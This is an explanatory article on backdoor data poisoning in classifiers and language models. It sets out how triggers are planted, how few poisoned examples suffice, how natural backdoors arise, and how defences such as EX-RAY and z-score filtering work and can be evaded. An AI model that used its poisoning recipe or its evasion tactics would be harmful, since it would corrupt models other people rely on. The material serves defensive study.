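# Testing Whether a Poisoned Classifier Has Learned a Concept or a Shortcut

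## Poisoned classifiers, concepts and shortcuts

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels. For example, a sentiment classifier takes a film review and returns "positive" or "negative". A classifier learns its rule for assigning labels from labelled examples that a developer collects. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match most of those labels. The learned rule fits the examples, but it may not be the rule the developer had in mind.

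Data poisoning exploits this gap by changing part of a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that attackers have the opportunity to do this because developers gather much of their data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. Some poisoning lowers overall accuracy, which routine testing exposes. A backdoor is harder to notice because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In one early demonstration, a small yellow sticker on a stop sign made an image classifier return "speed limit".

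The sticker is a fixed-pattern trigger, a trigger defined by its exact form, like a particular word, phrase or patch of pixels. A semantic trigger depends on meaning, so many different wordings or images can express it.

### The simplest backdoor attack

The basic recipe requires no knowledge of the model. For an attacker who wants a digit classifier to answer "7" on demand, it runs as follows:

1. Choose some training images of other digits.
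2. Add the trigger to each, for example a small white square in the bottom right corner.
3. Change the label of each to 7.
4. Wait for the developer to train on the whole collection as usual.

The altered images still look like threes and zeros, so the shapes of the digits don't support the new label, and only the square predicts it. Training reinforces any feature that reduces error, and the square does so easily for these images, so the classifier learns it like any other predictive feature, such as the loop of a 6. After training, anyone can make the classifier answer 7 by adding the square to a new image, while images without the square get ordinary answers. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered.

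Changing the label is the recipe's weak point, since a person who inspects the data will find an obvious 3 marked as a 7. Clean-label attacks keep every label correct by adding the square only to real sevens. But the classifier can then predict the label from the shape alone, so relying on the square does little to reduce its training error. To get around this, attackers first distort the sevens to make their shape a less reliable guide, then add the square. These attacks usually need more poisoned examples than attacks that change labels. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) found that two clean-label attacks worked on only 48% and 2% of triggered images when a tenth of the target class was poisoned, and raised the share to half for its main comparison.

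### Clean accuracy and attack success

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs without the trigger. For the attack success rate, a tester takes inputs from other classes, adds the trigger, and counts the share that the model assigns to the attacker's label. Write $f$ for the model, $y$ for the true label of input $x$, $x_{t}$ for the same input with the trigger added, and $a$ for the attacker's label:

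$$\text{clean accuracy} = P(f(x) = y), \qquad \text{attack success rate} = P(f(x_{t}) = a \mid y \neq a)$$

An attacker wants high attack success and high clean accuracy, and can usually get both. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested ordinary classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Attack success ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, with a simple linear model and a 20% poison rate. In the same study, flipping labels without adding a trigger visibly reduced accuracy.

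There is a mathematical reason to expect so little warning. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact solution for a single artificial neuron trained to separate two bell-shaped clouds of data after an attacker has shifted and relabelled a fraction $\pi$ of one cloud. The poison moves the boundary closer to one class and further from the other, and to first order the two effects on accuracy cancel. The remaining loss is proportional to $\pi^2$, so a tenth as much poison causes about a hundredth of the accuracy loss. Real networks are far more complex than a single neuron, but the measurements on digits and clothing are consistent with this result.

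### How few poisoned examples suffice

The best-known figures come from generative language models, which write text instead of returning a label. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

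The pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German in response to a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to raise attack success above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. They concluded that attack success depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the dataset.

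Later work supports the emphasis on counts, but the number of poisoned examples needed varies and can be well above 250. The sweep in *SilentCall* (2026), 161 training runs on a language model with a more complicated planted behaviour, never produced a working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data. In one set of GPT-3.5 runs, Souly and colleagues saw the required number rise from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. Even 2,500 poisoned documents can be too few for a reliable backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used that many to plant a different behaviour, issuing an attacker's command, but the finished model did so on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

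Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever the user's name was Michael. The model never did so with the poisoned examples alone, but when they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. With that much clean data, the backdoor still needed about 500 poisoned examples to take hold.

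*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor a linear classifier or a network from a common family of neural networks, though it doesn't show that the attack is practical. An attacker can also make up for having fewer poisoned examples by using a stronger, more visible trigger. In Seddik and Seddik's simplified setting, cutting the amount of poison a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times stronger if the model's internal features are fixed, but only about three times stronger if the model learns its features, as modern networks do. A tiny poison rate or a large clean dataset therefore offers little reassurance.

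### What the two numbers leave open

Suppose a poisoned sentiment classifier has a clean accuracy of 95% and an attack success rate of 100%. It labels 95% of the clean test reviews correctly, but it may do so without having learned sentiment. The test reviews usually come from the same source as the training reviews and share their surface cues, which are properties of form such as particular words, formatting or length. If angry reviewers on one website tend to write at length, review length will predict the label in both sets. A classifier that relies on length has learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when its link to the concept is broken. The attack success rate is also ambiguous, because the tester normally inserts the same trigger that the attacker used in training. The classifier would score 100% whether it had memorised the trigger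 string or learned what the string means.

The digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues shows how misleading a success rate can be. They took a small network that already recognised MNIST digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white square in the bottom right corner and the label 7. The training set also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, half of them with a square in the opposite corner, so that the network could not simply classify any image with a square as a 7. After training, the network classified nearly every 0 to 4 with the trigger as a 7. Someone who tested only those digits would measure an almost perfect success rate and conclude that the square now meant "7".

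The network had mostly learned to call low digits sevens. It classified 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 with no trigger at all, and the same square produced a 7 on only 9.8% of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. Clarke and colleagues then repeated the training with 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 added. Digits without the trigger almost never came out as 7, and the square now turned 60.5% of the 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s into 7s. Success on triggered low digits stayed near 100%, even though the two networks had learned quite different rules.

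Measuring clean accuracy would have revealed a problem with the first network, which failed on half the digits, but it would not have shown that the square's effect in the second network still depended heavily on the digit underneath.

### Clever Hans and a working definition

A concept is a property defined by meaning that can appear in many surface forms. Telling a concept from the cues that accompany it is an old experimental problem, and the most famous case is Clever Hans, a horse that performed arithmetic for German audiences in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. A commission of thirteen people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the question, whether that person knew the answer, and whether Hans could see them. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he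 couldn't. People tensed as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed when Hans reached it, which was when he stopped tapping.

More exhibitions would never have shown whether Hans knew the answer or was responding to the questioner's posture, because the right answer and the telltale posture always occurred together. Pfungst had to separate them. Critics have noted that his tests were incomplete because he never deliberately used the body language to make Hans stop at a wrong number, which would have shown that the cue was enough by itself.

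The same logic yields a working definition. *A classifier has learned a concept to the degree that its output follows the concept when surface cues vary, and stays put when surface cues vary and the concept does not.*

For sentiment, the first requirement means that turning praise into complaint should change the label equally in long and short reviews, and in slang and formal prose. The second means that turning "a gripping film" into "I could not look away" should not change the label. Neither requirement is sufficient alone. A classifier that labeled every review "positive" would be stable under rewording, and one that responded only to the word "gripping" would react correctly whenever a reviewer used it.

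The phrase "to the degree" also matters, because a classifier may track sentiment in plain statements but not in sarcasm. The definition is about behaviour, whether or not the classifier understands anything. It also applies to a backdoor if the appearance of the attacker's label replaces the ordinary output and the property behind the trigger replaces sentiment.

### A running example and three questions

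The distinction between learning a concept and learning a shortcut matters in practice for the attack in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (Yavuz and Gursoy, 2024). Yavuz and Gursoy wanted sentiment classifiers to associate strong male actors with negative reviews, so they inserted the sentence "He is a strong actor" into some of the training reviews and labeled those reviews negative.

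They used the IMDb dataset of 50,000 film reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which has 11,855 single sentences. They dropped the SST sentences with neutral sentiment. They attacked seven types of model. Four were traditional classifiers that took their input from Doc2Vec, which turns a document into a list of numbers. The fifth was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text in sequence, which they trained from scratch. The last two were BERT and RoBERTa, larger networks already trained on general text. Before poisoning, the models correctly labelled between 68% and 93% of test reviews.

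The poison rate ranged from 1% to 15%; on IMDb, 1% is at most 500 reviews. Yavuz and Gursoy also tried "powerful", "capable" and "vigorous" in place of "strong" to see whether the word's rarity mattered. "Strong" occurs 1,681 times in IMDb and "vigorous" 18 times. Their main results use "powerful". They measured clean accuracy and the share of positive test reviews that the models classified as negative after the trigger was inserted. Because the second measure might capture only memorisation, they added tests with unseen synonyms and with paraphrases, and the models' results on these differed widely.

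The inserted sentence has a fixed wording, a particular adjective, a male pronoun, the word "actor" and a favourable opinion. These features all occur together in the poisoned reviews, always with a negative label, so any of them could activate the backdoor. Finding out what happened in such a classifier involves three separate questions.

- *Does the classifier still use the concept its developer wanted it to learn?* Here that concept is sentiment, and the question is about reviews without the trigger. Poisoning might have left the classifier's handling of sentiment intact, or the classifier might have depended on shortcuts before the attacker ever touched the data.
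- *Does the backdoor respond to a concept or to a fixed pattern?* A classifier that turns negative only at "strong actor" has a narrow fault. If it also turns negative at "his performance had real force", it has something closer to the prejudice that Yavuz and Gursoy set out to plant.
- *Is the inspection tool itself reading surface cues?* Many tools are models in their own right. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier trained to predict a property from another model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. Suppose a tester trains a probe to recognise praise of male actors, and every positive example contains the words "He is". The probe can score perfectly by detecting those two words, whatever the sentiment classifier has learned.

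Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A classifier may judge ordinary reviews by their sentiment but label a review negative whenever it contains one memorised phrase. Another may label a review negative whenever it praises a male actor, yet judge ordinary reviews by their length.

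## Why a planted trigger can look like an ordinary feature

A developer who finds that a classifier responds to something odd usually wants to know whether somebody planted the response. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that the training data alone cannot show this. A trigger is a feature that predicts a label, and so are many ordinary features in a dataset. Without some assumption about the clean data or the attack, no method can distinguish the trigger from those features.

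The argument is aimed at defences that treat poisoned examples as outliers. Robust statistics, the study of contaminated data, has methods for finding outliers with guarantees, but the guarantees depend on knowing how the clean data is distributed, for instance that it roughly follows a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for photographs, so an image that looks out of place may be an attacker's work or one of the rare but genuine images found in any large collection.

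### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained classifier towards "cat". A tool that flagged the altered images would also have had to flag ordinary photographs of cats in hats.

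An attacker may not need to alter the training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and pasting a small tennis ball into another picture can make a normally trained classifier answer "tennis ball". That answer is defensible because the picture now contains a tennis ball, but the error is clearer with deer antlers. The developers of ABS, a program that scans models for backdoors, found that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, are more likely to answer "deer" when antlers appear on something that isn't a deer. Antlers are a good sign of deer in the training images, and the classifiers rely on them too heavily.

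### What defences assume

Since the data don't distinguish triggers from other features, every defence has to make an assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions, each of which can fail.

| Assumption | How defences use it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate inside the model | Look for outliers or clusters among the activations | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison whose activations mix with clean ones |
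| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch | Search for patterns of that form | The hat has a different form and still looks natural |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones | Remove examples that don't help with the rest | Clean-label poison has correct labels, so it can help |
| Features too common for the attacker to outnumber are enough for good accuracy | Train separate models on separate parts of the data, so that a few poisoned examples cannot change the combined answer | Many useful features are rare, so the guarantee covers only a few poisoned examples before accuracy suffers |

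They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, because this fits the attacker's aim. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to worry about the planted one first.

### Measuring the strength of a feature

The assumption needs a definition of strength. Khaddaj and colleagues treat a feature as a yes-or-no function $\phi$ of an image, such as "contains a red square". The feature's support, $\Phi(S)$, is the set of examples in the training set $S$ that have the feature. A trigger's support includes every poisoned example and any clean example that happens to contain the trigger.

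The output function $g_\phi(k)$ describes how a model treats the feature after seeing it $k$ times. To estimate it, one trains many models on random subsets $S'$ of the training set and keeps those whose subset has exactly $k$ examples with the feature. One then tests each model on examples that have the feature but were not in its subset, and averages the results:

$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \Phi(S)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z; S') \;\big|\; |\Phi(S')| = k,\ z \notin S'\big]\Big]$$

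Here $f(z; S')$ is the margin on example $z$ of a model trained on $S'$: the model's score for the label that $z$ has in the dataset, minus its highest score for any other label. A poisoned example has the attacker's label, so a large margin on it means that the attack is working. The strength of the feature is the change that one more example brings:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A few more pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Another picture with grass in it changes accuracy very little.

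To see how a trigger behaves on this measure, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to a single class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, so the number of training images with a red square, $k$, varied by chance from model to model. As $k$ grew, the margin on poisoned images rose steadily, while the margin on clean images stayed flat. Because each model was small, training a set of 100,000 took about a day on sixteen graphics processors.

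We can expect a successful trigger to be strong. With no poisoned examples, the model should not give the attacker's label to images with the trigger, so $g$ starts low. The model should give them that label once all the poisoned examples are included, so $g$ must climb steeply somewhere in between. Where it climbs matters, but this argument doesn't determine the location.

### Finding the strongest feature

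A defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so Khaddaj and colleagues estimate, for every pair of training images, how much training on one raises the margin on the other. They do this by fitting a linear formula to the results of the 100,000 models. Poisoned images should then stand out as a group whose members raise one another's margins, because each one teaches the model to give the attacker's label to the rest.

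Finding the best such group exactly would take too long, so the defender runs an approximate search from 1,000 random starting points for each of ten group sizes, from 10 images to 5,120. Images that appear often in the resulting groups get high scores. The defender then deletes the top-scoring tenth of the dataset and trains a new model on the rest.

They tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, half of them clean-label, with poison rates between 1.5% and 10%. Without a defence, attack success ranged from 16% to 99%. Deletion and retraining brought it below 4% in every case and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival method that assumes poisoned examples don't help with clean ones did slightly better on six attacks, with success rates under 1%. On the two clean-label attacks that altered the images only by adding the trigger, the rival method left success rates of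 10% and 26%, the kind of failure you would expect from its assumption.

One attack nearly defeated the approach. It poisoned 5% of the images, and its trigger worked on 96% of images, but the trigger's estimated strength barely separated poisoned images from clean ones, scoring 61 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Khaddaj and colleagues had trained each model on half of the dataset, which still contained well over a thousand poisoned images. Adding one more made no difference, so the estimated strength was close to zero. When they trained each model on 30% of the data instead, the separation rose to 99.

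Strength here means the effect of adding one more training example, and a trigger can completely control a finished model while scoring close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues could spot the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned. A defender without that knowledge would have to try several subset sizes. The method also cannot identify who created the feature it finds, and in a clean dataset the strongest feature would be a natural one.

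### Backdoors that nobody planted

Natural features that act like triggers are common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 models trained in the standard way: 40 image classifiers, 14 text models and two models for analysing software. They counted a natural backdoor wherever one fixed change to the input could make a model assign a chosen label to most inputs without changing how a person would classify them. They searched for these changes by optimisation, adjusting a candidate trigger step by step until it worked, and kept only triggers no larger than the one in the corresponding planted attack.

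Researchers found 315 natural backdoors, which are triggers that nobody planted, and every model they tested had at least one. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 94% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class, while the planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a sentiment classifier that nobody had attacked, adding the single word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of the test reviews. Yavuz and Gursoy had to poison their training data to get a similar effect from "He is a strong actor".

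Some of the 315 are less alarming than others. One type of trigger replaces half of the picture with half of a picture from another class, and on the CIFAR-10 models it succeeded 99.95% of the time on average. Tao and colleagues call this unsurprising, and a person probably wouldn't always give such a picture its original label either. Small patches succeeded 88% of the time. Triggers that slightly warp the whole image succeeded only 31.5% of the time, and Tao and colleagues concluded that this kind has no natural counterpart.

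The training data appears to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five models with other architectures. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. On three of the models, the weakest type changed the predicted label to the target for about half of the images, compared with 10% for random guessing. The models had little in common except their training set, so they had probably learned the same misleading cues from it. Counting which words or patterns accompany which labels can reveal some of these cues before training.

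*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) reports that a trigger, a pair of sunglasses, had a success rate of 26% on one network and 16% on another before the attacker added any images. With poison in the training set, the rate on the first network rose to 62%, and filtering the data reduced it to 6%. That is lower than the rate without poison, which suggests that the filter also removed some of the clean images behind the natural effect. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) also attributes natural backdoors in language models for program code to shortcut-like correlations in clean data.

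Defences designed for planted triggers do poorly against natural ones. STRIP, for example, overlays an input with many clean images and flags it if the model's prediction hardly changes, on the theory that a planted trigger overrides everything else. Against natural patches that worked on any image, STRIP missed fewer than 20% of inputs on only 3 of 20 ImageNet models. Natural triggers use features that the model learned in the ordinary way, and these blend in with the features of the overlaid images. Retraining a model on the triggers found by Tao and colleagues worked better against patches. On one model, it cut their success rate from 95% to 27% and lowered clean accuracy by two points, but it did nothing against the half-and-half pictures.

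### EX-RAY: comparing a trigger with the difference between two classes

Natural backdoors caused practical problems in TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, had teams scan large sets of models to find the backdoored ones. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that natural backdoors make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from one that somebody has attacked. In the programme's second round, the ABS scanner could wrongly flag more than 400 of 552 clean models when it had to look for large triggers.

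Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, traced many of these false alarms to classes that resemble each other. One clean model had two classes of synthetic road sign, both blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. ABS found a "trigger" that made the model classify the first sign as the second, and the trigger looked like the second sign's symbol. Similarly, a small patch resembling a junco's eye and beak made a clean ImageNet model misclassify 78% of hummingbirds.

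EX-RAY is a second stage that checks the triggers a scanner has found. Its principle is that a natural trigger should consist of the features that distinguish the two classes anyway, whereas a planted one should bring in something else. Suppose that the scanner has found a trigger that turns images of class $V$ into class $T$. EX-RAY then works as follows:

1. Choose a late layer of the network and record its activations for a few clean images of $V$ and of $T$.
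2. Find the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between the two classes also swaps the model's answers. This set is the mask $M_1$.
3. Do the same for images of $V$ with and without the trigger, which gives a second mask, $M_2$.
4. Compare the masks. If they overlap heavily, treat the trigger as natural.

A mask assigns each neuron a number between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (swap it completely). Write $a(x)$ for the activations on input $x$, and $r$ for the rest of the network, which turns activations into a label. The mask in step 2 has to satisfy two conditions at once:

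$$r\big((1-M)\cdot a(x_V) + M \cdot a(x_T)\big) = T$$
$$r\big((1-M)\cdot a(x_T) + M \cdot a(x_V)\big) = V$$

The optimisation starts with every mask entry at 1, which swaps all the features and so must swap the answers. It then shrinks the mask as far as the conditions allow. Features have to be copied in both directions because a trigger can work by hiding the marks of class $V$ without adding any marks of class $T$, and copying in only one direction would miss this.

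The comparison in step 4 counts a trigger as natural if

$$\sum_i \min(M_1[i], M_2[i]) > \beta \cdot \min\Big(\sum_i M_1[i],\ \sum_i M_2[i]\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The search for masks is partly random, so two masks can have the same effect without sharing many neurons. EX-RAY therefore also uses each mask in the other's place, and accepts the trigger as natural if the answers still swap more than 80% of the time.

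Liu and colleagues ran ABS alone and then with EX-RAY on models from three TrojAI rounds and on a few ImageNet models. They set ABS to find as many triggers as possible, which made the test hard.

| Models and planted trigger | Backdoored models caught: ABS alone | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged: ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
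| Round 2, photo filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, photo filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, photo filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patch | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed at least 78% of the false alarms in every row, but it also wrongly cleared up to 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had caught, and it cannot recover any that ABS missed. It also helped with semantic triggers, although the samples were small. In one test, the trigger was two kinds of object appearing together, such as a car and an aeroplane. ABS flagged all 5 backdoored models and all 20 clean ones. EX-RAY cut the false alarms to 4 and still flagged all 5 backdoored models.

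EX-RAY's mistakes follow from its principle. In one backdoored model, the two classes differed mainly in having red or white borders, and the attacker's trigger was also a red polygon, so EX-RAY classed it as natural. In one clean model, two signs were so alike that almost any disturbance, even a pattern that resembled neither sign, turned one into the other, and EX-RAY failed to remove the false alarm. An attacker can also try to cause such mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained a model so that its activations on triggered images resembled those of the target class. At the strongest setting that still gave a usable model, the scan caught the backdoored model but also flagged 65% of 20 clean ones. The attack also reduced the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% at the weakest setting to 82%.

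EX-RAY thus also assumes that attackers choose triggers unlike the features that separate the classes. It measures how closely a suspected trigger resembles those features. If cats in web photos wore hats more often than dogs do, a classifier could learn to associate hats with cats without any attacker. EX-RAY might still report the hat as planted, because cats differ from dogs mostly in other ways.

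### When a model has room for a backdoor

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows exactly when an attacker can plant a trigger in a simplified setting. There are two labels, and the learner picks a rule from a fixed family $\mathcal{H}$ that fits the training data as well as possible. The family contains a rule $h^*$ that labels everything correctly, and adding the trigger doesn't change an input's true label.

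Their central quantity is memorisation capacity. Roughly, it is the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that the learner could label in any way at all without changing its answers on ordinary data. More precisely, it is the largest $k$ for which there are non-overlapping sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some rule $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

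$$h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(h(x) = h^*(x)\big) = 1$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean data. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if this capacity, counted over sets of triggered inputs, is at least one, and that it cannot succeed if the capacity is zero. A capacity of $k$ leaves room for $k$ backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples that the attack needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, which fits what Souly and colleagues later measured in language models.

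If the corner pixel is black in every clean image, the clean data don't constrain the weight a linear classifier gives it, so an attacker can influence that weight by lighting up the pixel in the poisoned images. In general, if the data vary in only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least $d - s$. The capacity is zero if the clean data fill a solid region with no dents or gaps and the classifier's boundary must pass through a fixed central point. Any such classifier that fit the poisoned examples would then misclassify some clean data.

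Manoj and Blum calculate the capacity only for simple families of rules like these. Their condition also concerns triggered inputs that almost never occur in clean data. Antlers and tennis balls do occur in clean data, so a classifier can learn to rely on them too much without any spare capacity in this sense.

They also prove that removing enough poisoned examples and learning a classifier that resists backdoors are nearly the same problem, because a solution to one yields a solution to the other. But the proof assumes that the learner already knows which changes an attacker might make to an input.

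### Attackers who control training

The attackers discussed so far only supply data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. They show that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest company could plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

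In one construction, the company adds a digital signature checker to the classifier. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The checker reads part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and overrides the classifier's ordinary answer if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ, so testing the classifier's answers won't reveal the change. Someone who examined the code might still notice the checker, because the construction doesn't try to hide it.

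A second construction applies to certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights come from a random number generator. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with numbers that contain a secret pattern. Adding a fixed key to any input then flips the classifier's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish this network from an honest one, even given all the weights and training data, unless it can also solve problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. However, an observer who learns the key from a single triggered input can use it on any other, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training.

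These proofs don't apply to an attacker who can only poison data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that such an attacker can't make a backdoor fully undetectable, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces in a model's activations. In practice, the traces can be hard to use. When Khaddaj and colleagues tested a well-known defence that looks for them, it cut the success rate of two clean-label attacks to under 1%, but one attack that changed labels still succeeded 95% of the time.

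### Dependence and origin

Liu and colleagues give good reasons for wanting to know where a backdoor came from. Users can tolerate a classifier that confuses two similar birds, but they shouldn't use one that somebody has sabotaged. But suppose two developers hold identical copies of a dataset that includes cats in hats. In one case an attacker edited the hats into the photos, and in the other the cats were wearing them when photographed. If both developers train in the same way, they get the same classifier, and any test of the data or the classifier gives the same result. To find out who was responsible, they need other evidence, such as a record of edits or an earlier copy of the data. Tao and colleagues relied on such evidence when they described their 56 models as normally trained, since the models came from PyTorch's official site and popular public repositories.

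An experiment can test what the classifier's output depends on. A tester can add "tomatoes" to a thousand positive reviews and count how many the classifier labels negative, then do the same with "He is a strong actor". The procedure is the same whether the dependence comes from an attacker or an accident of the data. However, the tester has to think of the feature first. Guessing would not find a signature backdoor, but it is more likely to work against poisoned data, because the classifier can only learn a feature that appears in its training examples.

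## Baselines that see only surface cues

A tester with no particular trigger in mind can search the training data for features that predict the label better than they should. In text, the simplest features to check are single words. A word unrelated to the label should appear in each class roughly in proportion to the size of the class, but a word that an attacker has planted usually won't.

### Scoring a word's link to a label

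The z-score measures how far a word departs from that proportion. Let $n$ be the number of training examples that contain the word, $\hat{p}$ the share of those examples that have the target label, and $p_0$ the share of the whole training set that has it. Then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

The denominator is the typical size of a chance difference between $\hat{p}$ and $p_0$, and it shrinks as the word appears in more examples. Suppose two classes are of equal size, so $p_0 = 0.5$. A word that appears in 200 examples, 190 of them in the target class, has $\hat{p} = 0.95$ and a z-score of $0.45/0.0354$, or about 12.7. A word that appears in 20 examples, 16 of them in the target class, has $\hat{p} = 0.8$ and a z-score of only $0.3/0.112$, or about 2.7.

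If the tester had picked one word in advance, a score beyond 1.96 in either direction would be significant at the usual 5% level. But a tester who scores 30,000 words unrelated to the label should expect about 1,500 of them to pass that threshold by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, the tester can divide the 5% by 30,000, which raises the threshold to about 4.8. The first word still passes easily and the second fails. A word that appears in only one of two equal classes scores $\sqrt{n}$, so it must appear in about 23 examples to pass.

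In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed this test for finding shortcuts in ordinary datasets. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should predict the label, because even "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They scored all 28,000 words in SNLI, a large set of labelled sentence pairs, and found that many common words, including "for", "to" and "there", were significantly linked to a label. These links affected a trained model, which, given only a single word, assigned the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for high-scoring words than for low-scoring ones.

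Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the skew, and it raises the z-score. A word that appears in 20,000 examples, 52% of them in one class, has a z-score of 5.7, even though knowing that the word is present barely helps predict the class. The z-score therefore measures how sure we can be that a link exists, while $\hat{p}$ shows how strong it is.

An attacker might prefer common words because poisoning gives them lower scores. Suppose an attacker adds Yavuz and Gursoy's sentence "He is a strong actor" to 500 IMDb reviews labelled negative, and that the 1,681 existing uses of "strong" are in separate reviews, split evenly between the classes. "Strong" would then score about 10.7. "Vigorous", with only 18 existing uses, would score about 22. Both would score higher than unrelated words, but so would "awful" and "wonderful", which predict sentiment because they express it.

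### Filtering poisoned text

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, used the z-score to filter training data. Since many harmless words have high scores, they flagged only words whose scores were about 18 standard deviations from the average. They then deleted every training example that contained a flagged word and had the label it predicted. A second version scored grammatical structures instead of words, and a third applied both filters in turn.

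They tested the filters on four datasets: SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank; OLID, which covers offensive language; AG News, which has four news topics; and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. They poisoned 20% of each training set in three ways. One attack inserted rare strings such as "cf" and "tq", and another inserted a whole sentence, such as "I watched this movie". The third, the syntactic attack, paraphrased the text to fit an unusual sentence pattern, so that "it's a charming and often affecting journey" became "when he's charming, he's charming".

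The word filter caught all the poison from the first two attacks on every dataset. It usually removed little clean data, but it deleted 24.6% of the clean SST-2 examples when the trigger was "I watched this movie", presumably because those words are common in film reviews. With the combined filter, the attacks succeeded about as often as they did on a model trained the same way without the poison.

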